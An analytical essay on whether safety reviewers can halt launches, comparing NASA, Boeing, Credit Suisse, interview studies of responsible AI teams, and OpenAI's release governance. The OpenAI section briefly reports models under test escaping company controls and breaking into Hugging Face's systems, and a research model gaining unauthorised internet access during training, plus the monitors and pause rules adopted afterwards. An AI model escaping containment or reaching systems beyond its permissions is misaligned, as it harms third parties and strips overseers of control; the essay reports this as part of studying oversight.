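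The main dispute over Columbia took place during the flight, after the launch decision. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing, and managers did not obtain them. The board noted that the engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe, this time without the photographs that might have proved it. Safety staff attended the meetings but didn't press the engineers' case. Managers had also had a chance to stop launches in October 2002, when foam came off another shuttle, but they cleared the next flight. No move to recast safety staff as enablers explains any of this. NASA later gave technical authority to engineers outside the programme.

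At Boeing, the reviewers' position changed before two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees certify parts of a design on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers and deal with them directly, but from 2009 Boeing chose and supervised them under a new system. They could still refuse to sign, but they now depended more on Boeing, whose work they were checking.

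In 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which investigated the crashes, published results from a survey of these employees that Boeing had conducted in 2016. Of the respondents, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also reported that FAA managers overrode their own specialists and sided with Boeing on how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected from engine debris.

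Neither finding explains the crashes by itself. The survey was not specific to the MAX, and the rudder cables had nothing to do with the accidents. In 2015 a Boeing engineer had asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, the weakness that later proved fatal. But Boeing later made the software more powerful, and important FAA officials didn't know, so they could not have refused the change even if they had been under no pressure.

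### Why people leave a power to stop unused

Many industrial companies tell every worker they may stop a job they think is unsafe. Weber and colleagues' 2018 field study of why workers often don't use this authority takes its title from one answer, "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done". Stopping a job causes a visible delay, but no one can be sure an accident would have happened, and the work still has to be done afterwards.

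Credit Suisse showed the same reluctance. Staff on the trading side called the right to demand more margin from Archegos at three days' notice a "nuclear" option, and never seriously considered using it because they thought it could end the relationship. Yet the bank's swap desk repeatedly refused to trade particular shares with Archegos at the existing margin. These smaller refusals did not threaten the relationship, but they did little to reduce the danger. A control function may need powers between these extremes, such as a freeze on new trades until the client returns to its limits. The Prudential Regulation Authority listed refusing further large trades among the steps the bank could have taken.

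### What disaster inquiries leave out

Inquiries begin with disasters, so they are a poor guide to how often a veto works. Suppose a safety team objects to 100 launches. Executives accept 80 of the objections and override 20, and one of those 20 launches ends in disaster. Investigators will find an ignored warning, and the team will look powerless even though it stopped most of the launches it objected to. At another company, executives override all 100 objections, and five launches end in disaster. Each of those five inquiries would read much like the first. There would be no inquiry into the 80 launches that the first team stopped, or into the overrides that did no harm, 19 at the first company and 95 at the second.

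Hindsight also makes warnings look more decisive than they did at the time, when there was reassuring evidence too. Archegos had never missed a margin call, even in the turbulent markets of early 2020, and in February 2021 it told the bank that it had $6.6 billion in cash and spare margin. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger disaster. Witnesses may also overestimate how readily they would have acted on a warning. Challenger's launch director told the commission that, had he known about the 53°F recommendation, he would not have launched below that temperature. He may have been right, but this was easier to say after seven people had died.

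Comparisons within a single case avoid some of these problems. NASA had called off Challenger's launch the day before the accident because of strong crosswinds, so it was able to stop the launch. Wind was a familiar reason for delay, but the launch criteria had no temperature limit for the seals, and the manager of the booster project complained that Thiokol was trying to create one on the eve of a launch. If a limit had been agreed in advance, the engineers would not have had to win an argument that night, though the waived constraint on the seals suggests that someone other than the project's manager would have had to enforce it.

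The other banks that traded with Archegos would make an even better comparison. Archegos told Credit Suisse's credit risk staff that those banks charged higher margins and adjusted them as its positions changed. Credit Suisse bore more than half of the banks' combined losses of roughly $10 billion. At some of the other banks, somebody presumably insisted on the stricter terms and won, but no comparable public inquiry has examined how.

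## Interview studies of responsible AI teams

Responsible AI teams work on the fairness, safety or social effects of a company's AI products. Interviews with their staff cover ordinary launches, which disaster inquiries leave out. Most of these teams are too new to have ever had the power to block launches. Many of their members present themselves as helping to make better products, often because they lack the authority to insist on anything.

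### What reviewers wanted and what they got

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. More than half worked alone on responsible AI, and 11 of them volunteered on top of their official jobs. Their employers mostly acted after bad press or under legal pressure. Some practitioners learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Most of those interviewed included compulsory reviews before new features launch in their description of an ideal future.

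Rakova and colleagues then ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how to improve an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted the company to first ask whether an AI system was appropriate, and to stop work if it wasn't. They proposed giving a veto that nobody could overrule to oversight committees, investors, board members and, through whistleblower protections, individual employees.

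Microsoft's security adviser had a weaker power, since executives could overrule the adviser. But the people at the workshop had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, and they didn't have to run the company. If ten people each held such a veto and each independently misjudged 2% of harmless products, the company would lose about 18% of those products. A right of appeal would reduce that loss but bring back the override that the groups wanted to rule out.

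By 2023, some companies had compulsory responsible AI reviews. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews conducted between February and July 2023 with 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at one of eight technology companies. At the companies with more developed programmes, a responsible AI review had become a step before release, alongside privacy, accessibility and security reviews. Specific people had to approve each stage. Product teams supplied risk assessments and test results, and participants said that senior leaders read them closely enough to question cherry-picked data. Some reviews had started as optional, with ethics staff "banging on virtual doors" to find willing teams, and became compulsory once leaders backed them.

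### Measuring problems and fixing them

These reviews were formally release gates, and Ahlawat and colleagues found that they strengthened the ethics teams' position in negotiations. But the teams still had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Fixing a problem, unlike measuring it, may disrupt a product team's plans by delaying the launch or removing a feature. One company added a fairness metric to the system it used to compare versions of its products. A participant said that including the metric was one thing, but "having people take action on it is another".

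An applied scientist who joined a major launch to help reduce its harms recalled being told that the product would ship in three months: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team feared misuse and wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team saw that capability as an exciting feature to sell and refused to reduce it at all. The product team kept the disputed feature but accepted the cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. A company that counted accepted recommendations would record this as a success for the ethics team, even though it lost the argument the product team cared about most.

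Product teams also controlled much of what the reviewers could see. One team gave the reviewers no way to test the version users would get, so they had to write their own scripts to collect its output. Release dates were sometimes secret, which made it hard to ask for anything that would take a long time. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that reviewers in this position will have little real authority, whatever power the procedures give them.

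The study describes no launch that an ethics team stopped. But its evidence that ethics teams were defeated is narrower than it looks, because the accounts of the launch instructions, the disputed feature and the missing test access all come from the same scientist. Many participants also admitted knowing little about how product teams reached their final decisions, so they may have had more or less influence than they realised.

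Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a way for companies to estimate how often they override warnings. A company that tests every update for bias can count how often the result crosses a warning threshold and the update goes ahead anyway. With an automated testing system, it could do this with little extra work. The company would also need to protect the threshold, because Credit Suisse dealt with a breached limit partly by choosing a milder test.

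### Three arguments that won changes

Ethics staff who couldn't insist had to persuade. Ahlawat and colleagues found that arguments worked when they appealed to regulation, product quality, or a crisis.

Regulation was the most effective. Laws on privacy and civil rights, including some not yet passed, led companies to set up whole teams to document their models or reduce bias in advert delivery. One participant recommended using company lawyers as arbiters, saying that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".

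That would be an effective veto, but the lawyer would hold it. The evidence is thin, because the speaker was a product manager who did ethics work as a volunteer, the paper includes no example of a launch where this happened, and the researchers did not seek out legal teams. Half the company lawyers in Nelson and Nielsen's study acknowledged that business people usually had the last word on legal risk. Both accounts could be right, because executives will find it easier to overrule a lawyer who says a plan is risky than one who says it is illegal.

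Relying on the law also changed what the teams worked on. Some moved most of their goals to compliance and had too few people left to work on explaining models to users or giving users more control. One participant said the team was now doing right by the company and "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products".

The plainest business case for ethics work is product quality. Ethics staff pointed out that customers won't want a chatbot that invents facts or insults them. Some participants said they made this case to win cooperation and avoid arguments about values, while others believed that an ethical product and a good product were much the same thing. In another study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), one interviewee hardly ever used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She approached them with the idea that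 "I'm here to help you make a better product", which is almost exactly how a business enabler would describe the job.

This argument is weakest for problems that affect small groups of users. Suppose a flaw makes a product useless to 1% of its ten million users. Fixing the flaw can increase the number of people the product serves by at most about 1%, so the fix will rank below any new feature that promises 3%, even though the flaw affects 100,000 people. An engineer in Ahlawat and colleagues' study ran into this problem when proposing to promote better local content about civic life. The product team objected that such a "little sliver of content" wouldn't affect its main targets.

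Pursuing quality can also conflict with ethical goals. Executives at one company wanted to cut all civic and political content to make the platform more entertaining, and an ethics-minded team had to argue that some of it was valuable. The quality argument fails when customers want the dangerous feature, as in the dispute over the generative AI product.

Ethics teams had the most freedom during elections, public unrest or scandals, when they could temporarily be "more heavy-handed in how we fix the model". Some of these changes lasted. For example, one engineer's method for distinguishing types of sensitive content, developed for such a period, grew into a broader project. But scandals usually come after launch. Participants who worked on generative AI at different companies said their colleagues had already known about some of the problems that dominated the news after release.

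### What the business case gave up

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version that a company can usefully release. Companies deal with an ethical problem if the law covers it, if it makes the product worse for many people, or if it has already embarrassed them. A product manager who worked on fairness said that when there was no legal risk and a fix would badly hurt the product's results, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road".

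The gains were still worth having, because a chatbot that stops insulting people is better for them whatever argument persuaded the product team to fix it. The study also does not show that ethics staff would have achieved more by talking about justice, since it has no comparison group of teams that tried. Staff at several companies had learned by trial and error which arguments worked, and they were probably right about their colleagues.

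Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff narrowed their proposals in advance because they expected product teams to resist. A count of how often ethics staff were overruled would leave out the requests they never made. The narrowing resembles the reluctance that critics of the enabler role predict, but these teams mostly started without a veto and adopted the language of business to make up for it, so they didn't lose one by adopting it.

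A review of 161 studies of people who build or oversee AI at companies found similar limits to the business case (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*). In many of these studies, practitioners said that arguments based on profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. Some companies adopted ethical practices only where these suited their business.

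### The risk of objecting

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics, and concluded that product managers held the power, as they controlled the time and money needed for any fix. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team when it was "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". A small minority of participants described a stronger system, in which every product had to be assessed at the start of development and sensitive products needed a committee's approval.

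Without such a system, the burden of proof tended to fall on the ethics staff. An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention had to help show that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw strong enough evidence. Thiokol's engineers also bore the burden of proof on the night before the Challenger launch, and in both cases the default was to go ahead.

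Being helpful also didn't reliably get ethics staff into projects early. Product teams often consulted them only after training the model, when a serious change would disrupt the schedule. Participants who had joined at the design stage described much better experiences. This is evidence against the idea that friendly teams hear about problems sooner, although we don't know how product teams would have treated an unfriendly one. A compulsory early assessment would solve the timing problem without depending on goodwill.

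Objecting could also harm a person's career. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company left because he expected to have to tell a team to "pull the plug on this before you launch it". He would have had no protection, and he thought people in that position were often too junior to make such decisions. Another participant said calling loudly for more caution "was a risky thing to do". People from marginalised groups often felt more obliged to speak up and more exposed when they did. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines, as a warning.

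These accounts mostly describe fear of what might happen, and the man who left did so before any such dispute. Fear is enough to keep people quiet, but it doesn't show how often companies punish objectors. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements. The sample could understate the problem, since people with the worst stories may have been the least free to tell them, or overstate it, since people with grievances may have been the most willing to talk.

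Whole teams were at risk too. Several people in Ahlawat and colleagues' study lost their jobs in layoffs before or after their interviews, and one said that such teams' work could be "wiped out overnight". A team that executives regard as an optional expense has good reason to choose its objections carefully, even if nobody has ever punished a member for raising one.

### Should product managers decide?

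Several participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study didn't want the final say on trade-offs. They saw their role as providing information and felt they lacked the background to decide. One of them was the scientist whose findings didn't matter to the launch. This scientist was frustrated by product teams that compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to benefit users and be affordable to run.

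This argument has merit, because a specialist in one kind of harm isn't well placed to judge what a product is worth, and a company in which every specialist could stop a launch might release very little. But the ethics staff's agreement is weaker support than it seems, because people often come to approve of arrangements they can't change. Ahlawat and colleagues think that in some cases the agreement reflected the staff's lack of control over products.

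The argument also depends on product managers weighing the harms before they decide. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that they do in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in related roles, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. One manager said that promotions were closely tied to shipping products. Another, describing how many teams a product passed through on its way to market, said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

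Most of the product managers saw themselves as guardrails who upheld standards set from above, and they expected more senior managers to make the ethical decisions. So the ethics staff may leave a decision to the product manager, who assumes that the ethics staff or a senior executive has already made it. A product can then launch without anyone having decided that its risks are acceptable. This can happen without anyone overriding an objection, because no objection reaches a person who thinks they are responsible for settling it.

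A right to advise has little value if the person making the decision doesn't ask for advice, and product managers may not know whom to ask. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology companies, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. They also spoke to a director who had never felt the need to consult his company's fairness team, because he thought the company was well managed and such problems rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms.

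The survey by Smith and colleagues provides less evidence about launches than the interviews do. Smith and colleagues list delaying a product among the actions that need an organisation's backing, but it wasn't one of the eight practices in the survey. Respondents whose organisations had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of reporting that they tried to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. But only 14% of all respondents reported doing this, and organisations that write policies probably differ in other ways. Some respondents may only have used AI tools in their own work. The answers are self-reported, and Google funded the research.

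The scientist's argument supports having one accountable decision-maker more than it supports giving that job to the product manager. Under the rules for US federal computer systems, the senior official who accepts the risk can't be the system's owner. A company could copy this by leaving routine trade-offs to product managers and sending serious unresolved objections to an executive whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. The product couldn't launch until the executive signed off. The ethics team still wouldn't have a veto, but nobody could launch a product by assuming that someone else had approved it.

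### How much has changed

Responsible AI work relies far less on lone volunteers than it did in 2019. According to a review by Deng and colleagues of studies published up to August 2025, research since 2023 more often describes specialised jobs, regular testing for bias, compulsory checklists and oversight committees. Some employees have documentation targets in their performance reviews. Companies have also started to prepare for new laws before anyone enforces them.

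Authority has not grown to match the new jobs and committees. More than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, reported that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other development. Leaders still tended to push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Formal algorithm review boards were rare, and existing ones often lacked clear authority, money or a place in the development process. Deng and colleagues warn that the new roles and committees may satisfy regulators without changing products, which Meyer and Rowan would have called decoupling.

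The figure of 120 is a count of papers, so it doesn't measure the share of companies with the problem. Researchers who interview the people doing this work will naturally hear about its frustrations, and 106 of the studies used interviews. Only two ran controlled experiments, so the studies offer plenty of testimony that ethics staff lack authority but hardly any experimental evidence on what would give them more.

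The review also found few studies of generative AI, and it lists frontier companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, that researchers still need to study. The speed and stakes of their work may make their internal politics different from those of older technology companies. For now, outsiders have to judge these companies mainly by their published rules and the disputes that have become public.

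## OpenAI: who can stop a release, and what the record shows

At OpenAI, internal safety reviewers advise on releases, and a committee of the nonprofit board can halt them. The committee's chair has testified that the committee formally asked for two delays and met no resistance. This is better evidence that the power to stop a release works in practice than most of the interview studies produced, but only a few board members hold that power. It is much harder to show that OpenAI's safety staff can stop a release themselves.

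### How OpenAI decides on a release

The main rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It is a frontier safety framework, meaning a company's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to develop or release a model. It covers three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A model that reaches the High level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level needs them during development too. Until OpenAI has worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs, it must "halt further development".

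Staff first test the model and report what it can do. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, judges whether the model has reached High or Critical capability. The group then reads a second report on the planned safeguards, judges whether they are good enough, and sends a recommendation to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. That person makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

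The advisory group can't delay a launch by withholding its opinion, because OpenAI's leadership may decide without it. The framework states explicitly that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Microsoft's security adviser had more power in 2012, because a product had to wait while the adviser and the product team disagreed. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has the last word within the group. A chair who objected too often might not be reappointed.

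A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, but the chief executive, who also answers for the company's commercial success, decides whether they are adequate. US rules for federal computer systems avoid this conflict by requiring someone other than the system's owner to accept the risk.

One provision lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. This makes an override more awkward, because a chief executive who launched a model against the group's advice would run some risk of the staff finding out.

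OpenAI may also reduce the safeguards it requires of its own models if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker protections. It must first confirm the facts, announce the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. These are real conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Bouvard and Lee's model of firms that drop risk management under competitive pressure suggests that the temptation to reduce safeguards will be strongest when several companies are close to releasing similar models.

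### Safety as a way to release

OpenAI doesn't seem to have called its safety staff business enablers, but the framework gives them a similar job. Its stated aim is to "safely unlock the beneficial uses" of powerful AI. The advisory group should make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. If the safeguards are good enough, the group recommends release. If it isn't sure, it asks for more tests, and if the safeguards fall short, it proposes better ones or different conditions for the release. The framework's list of options doesn't include recommending against release outright.

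This may matter less than it seems. Requiring better safeguards before a release amounts to a refusal if nobody knows how to build them, and a model that is too dangerous for the public may be safe to give to a few vetted users. Following the instruction to halt development at the Critical level would also be very disruptive. The concern is that in less extreme cases, a group with a duty to avoid disruption may settle for whatever safeguards fit the schedule.

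The company's job advertisements combine the same two roles. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness who would run the framework, set risk thresholds and work across the research, policy and product teams. Working closely with people who want to exceed those thresholds could give the head of preparedness an enabler's early knowledge of new models, but others would still hold the power to refuse a release.

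### How a board committee gained the power to halt releases

The present arrangements followed a bad year for OpenAI's reputation on safety. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led a team researching how to control future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests of a new model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. If the report was right, the deadline weakened the testing without anyone needing to overrule the testers.

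According to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into a board oversight committee in September 2024, with the authority to delay launches over safety concerns. The committee could therefore delay a launch before any regulator required it, but a company that grants such a power voluntarily can usually take it back.

That became harder in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. The business, which a nonprofit had controlled, became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit still appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026) examines one by one. Staff at two advocacy groups wrote the paper and consider the restructuring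 "a major loss for the public", so they are not neutral, but they credit OpenAI where they think it has complied.

Two of the concessions directly affect releases. When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can also require the company to reduce a risk, even by halting a model's release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings.

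On paper, the second concession gives the committee a veto. The first addresses the conflict of interest that Landier and colleagues modelled, but it will be hard to enforce. A director who approves a doubtful launch can always argue that the product will benefit humanity, and nobody can see whether the revenue forecast also influenced the decision.

The scope of the veto is also unclear. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. For example, the company could treat a decision to adopt a cheaper training method that makes a model harder to monitor as ordinary engineering rather than a safety matter, in which case the committee might never see it.

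### The critics' doubts about the committee

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members serve part-time, and the critics found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, though it had hired people to give away money. By September 2026, the nonprofit still had no chief executive.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority, but its part-time members will get most of their information from the company. No public evidence shows that the committee has staff, but it may have some, since OpenAI agreed to lend the nonprofit people and resources and has not disclosed what it provides. Borrowed staff would still depend on the company they were checking, as NASA's safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme before the Columbia accident.

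The critics' other main complaint is that the two boards are nearly the same. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sits on the company's board. These directors must ignore shareholders' interests when they discuss safety but may consider them when they discuss other matters, such as the budget. Under the agreements, OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. It had not done so by September. The two directors it had added that summer joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

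This overlap has some benefit, since directors who sit on the company's board hear about its plans early. The danger is that they also help make those plans. A director who has spent six months supporting a launch may find it hard to vote against it in the last week, even with no money at stake.

The critics also object to testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. He said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so his answer is weak evidence of how he sees the committee. Still, the description is odd, because the nonprofit's committee can halt the company's releases.

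### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

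The informal delays may be more revealing than the formal requests. If a question from the committee held up a model, the default was to wait for the committee's review. The advisory group has no such protection, because leadership can go ahead without it. A count of formal requests would miss most of the committee's informal influence.

The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Executives may have accepted the delays because they knew the committee could insist, or because it asked only for short delays that caused little disruption. Kolter's phrase "sort of formally requested" fits either reading. The testimony quoted by the critics doesn't show which models were delayed, for how long, or why. It also doesn't show whether the requests came before or after the October 2025 agreements, so the attorneys general may deserve no credit for the delays.

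Kolter was under oath, but he had an interest in showing that the committee worked, since he chaired it and the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. He also described delays, not refusals. No public evidence shows that the committee has cancelled a release or delayed one against the chief executive's wishes. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose, in its first annual report on its mission, when the committee had required changes or had delayed or halted a release. A list of those cases with dates and reasons would settle most of these questions.

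### Two sets of rules

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. It overlaps with the first document but differs in several ways that affect the power to stop a release.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
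|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own safety rules | Compliance with the law |
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Models covered | Models for release and some that only staff use | Mainly models already released |
| Response to the gravest risks | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Don't release the model while the risk is above acceptable levels |
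| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it where it judges this necessary and feasible | OpenAI may ask outside experts for input |
| Who decides on a release | The chief executive or a delegate | Leaves this to the Preparedness Framework |
| Who handles revisions | The advisory group recommends and leadership decides | The legal department runs the process, and the board committee sees major changes |

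Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. This is fair on the most important point, because the newer framework has no instruction to halt development, but it is less fair on others. An attack that killed 200 people and cost $5 billion would count as severe under the newer framework but fall below the older one's threshold. The newer framework also covers manipulation of the public, which OpenAI had dropped from the older one. The two differ only slightly on outside testing, since OpenAI promised it in 2025 only where the company itself thought it was needed.

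The critics' better argument is about enforcement. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, but the company's strongest promise, to halt development, is in the older one, which carries no such penalty. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer framework, it described the older one as still "the foundation" of its approach. The company could mean this and still prefer that a regulator not be able to enforce the promise.

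Neither document gives the safety staff a veto. Under the newer one, the advisory group and the heads of safety systems and preparedness may propose changes to the rules, but so may the company's executives and lawyers. For European purposes, the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee the risks.

OpenAI was slow to revise the older framework. It had committed to reviewing it at least once a year, but in September 2026 it was still using the April 2025 version, which doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but a model reached that level before the update. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company was preparing a new version in August. In late September, it was still working on a framework to codify its newest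 practices.

### What stopped in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped the company's controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had already connected suspicious activity with the test. They could have recommended stopping it, but they advised that stopping "was not required", according to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by Not For Private Gain. There is no sign that an executive overruled anyone.

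After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its research and reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. This gave it a second reason to slow down, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the Preparedness Framework required.

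In this case, a written rule seems to have changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI had set the threshold more than a year earlier and treated its own uncertainty as a reason for caution, so nobody had to prove that Astra was dangerous. Thiokol's engineers would have been in a far stronger position the night before the Challenger launch if NASA had agreed to such a rule for cold weather.

OpenAI went further on 18 August, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was on hold, and the company restarted it on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

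The last and broadest pause of the summer came after a research model gained limited internet access during training on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added protections, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

### Who decided

OpenAI's announcements mostly credit these decisions to "we", which could mean the advisory group, the research managers, the chief executive or all of them.

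| When | What stopped or waited | Who decided, on the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-May 2026 | Two models | The Safety and Security Committee asked for the delays |
| Before mid-May 2026 | An unknown number of other models | The committee's questions caused the delays |
| July 2026 | Some research after the Hugging Face breach | Unclear |
| 7 August 2026 | Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | Unclear, though the advisory group's duties include judging whether a model is Critical |
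| August 2026 | Two weeks of training, and the largest planned run | Probably senior executives |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Unclear |

The August entry is based on The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, which reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, the president, announced the pause themselves on social media. They may not have made the decision, but a pause on this scale would hardly have gone ahead without them. No regulator or other outsider appears to have ordered any of the pauses.

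The committee's two requests are the only publicly documented cases in which an identified overseer asked for a release to wait. The later pauses affected training more than releases, and they probably had the support of the executives who would otherwise have had to be overruled. They show that OpenAI can stop expensive work when its leaders are worried, but not what would have happened if the safety staff had been worried and the leaders had not.

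OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research from the pauses, and estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings, and that the pause could put their releases on different schedules. But a company that has just had an embarrassing breach also has commercial reasons to look careful, so a purely commercial calculation might have led to the same two-week pause.

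It is also doubtful that OpenAI followed its own rule exactly. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But it let some training and evaluation of Astra continue in August, under stricter security. Critics at Not For Private Gain complain that the company never wrote the standard and improvised those measures when it needed them. OpenAI could reply that it specified the safeguards in August and September, and that the rule doesn't require it to publish them in the framework first. But if the company can write the standard while the model is in training, the people who want to continue will strongly influence how demanding it is. OpenAI has since released Astra, so the rule delayed the model and added protections but didn't block it.

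One of the new rules does shift the burden of proof, so that safety staff don't have to persuade anybody that the danger is real. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. In the first public test, on 20 September, the system detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the alarm was for a critical boundary, they missed the 30-minute deadline by a wide margin.

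### Departures and dismissals

Rules like these depend on people willing to use them, and OpenAI lost several such people in 2026. CTech lists Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems, among the year's departures, along with chief futurist Joshua Achiam and ethics chief Chloé Bakalar, who had taken the post only the previous August. Heidecke announced his departure days before the Hugging Face breach. Executives with no safety role also left, and no public evidence shows that any of the three left because they had lost an argument about a launch.

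OpenAI also merged its safety and research organisations in July. A report that it had disbanded its preparedness team is disputed. Such a merger could help or hurt safety, because safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may learn more but object less, like the company lawyers who sat inside business units.

The most serious dispute began in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They gave their account the following week in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body.

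In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answer several allegations circulating about them. They deny leaking to the press and say they stayed within their jobs. They also say nobody had raised with them an allegation about a shared board-level memo, so they had no chance to respond to it. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that investigated the Hugging Face breach. They say OpenAI was still writing its policies for such investigations while this one was under way, and that Korbak made every effort to follow those policies as they then stood. They also say close communication with outsiders was essential to building trust.

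Balesni was working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

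Outsiders can't check the letter's account because the evidence behind the dismissals isn't public. Even if the three broke a rule about confidential information, their dismissal could still frighten colleagues who do similar work, which is the effect described in the letter. The letter contains no claim that any of them had tried to block a launch, so the company doesn't appear to have dismissed them for that.

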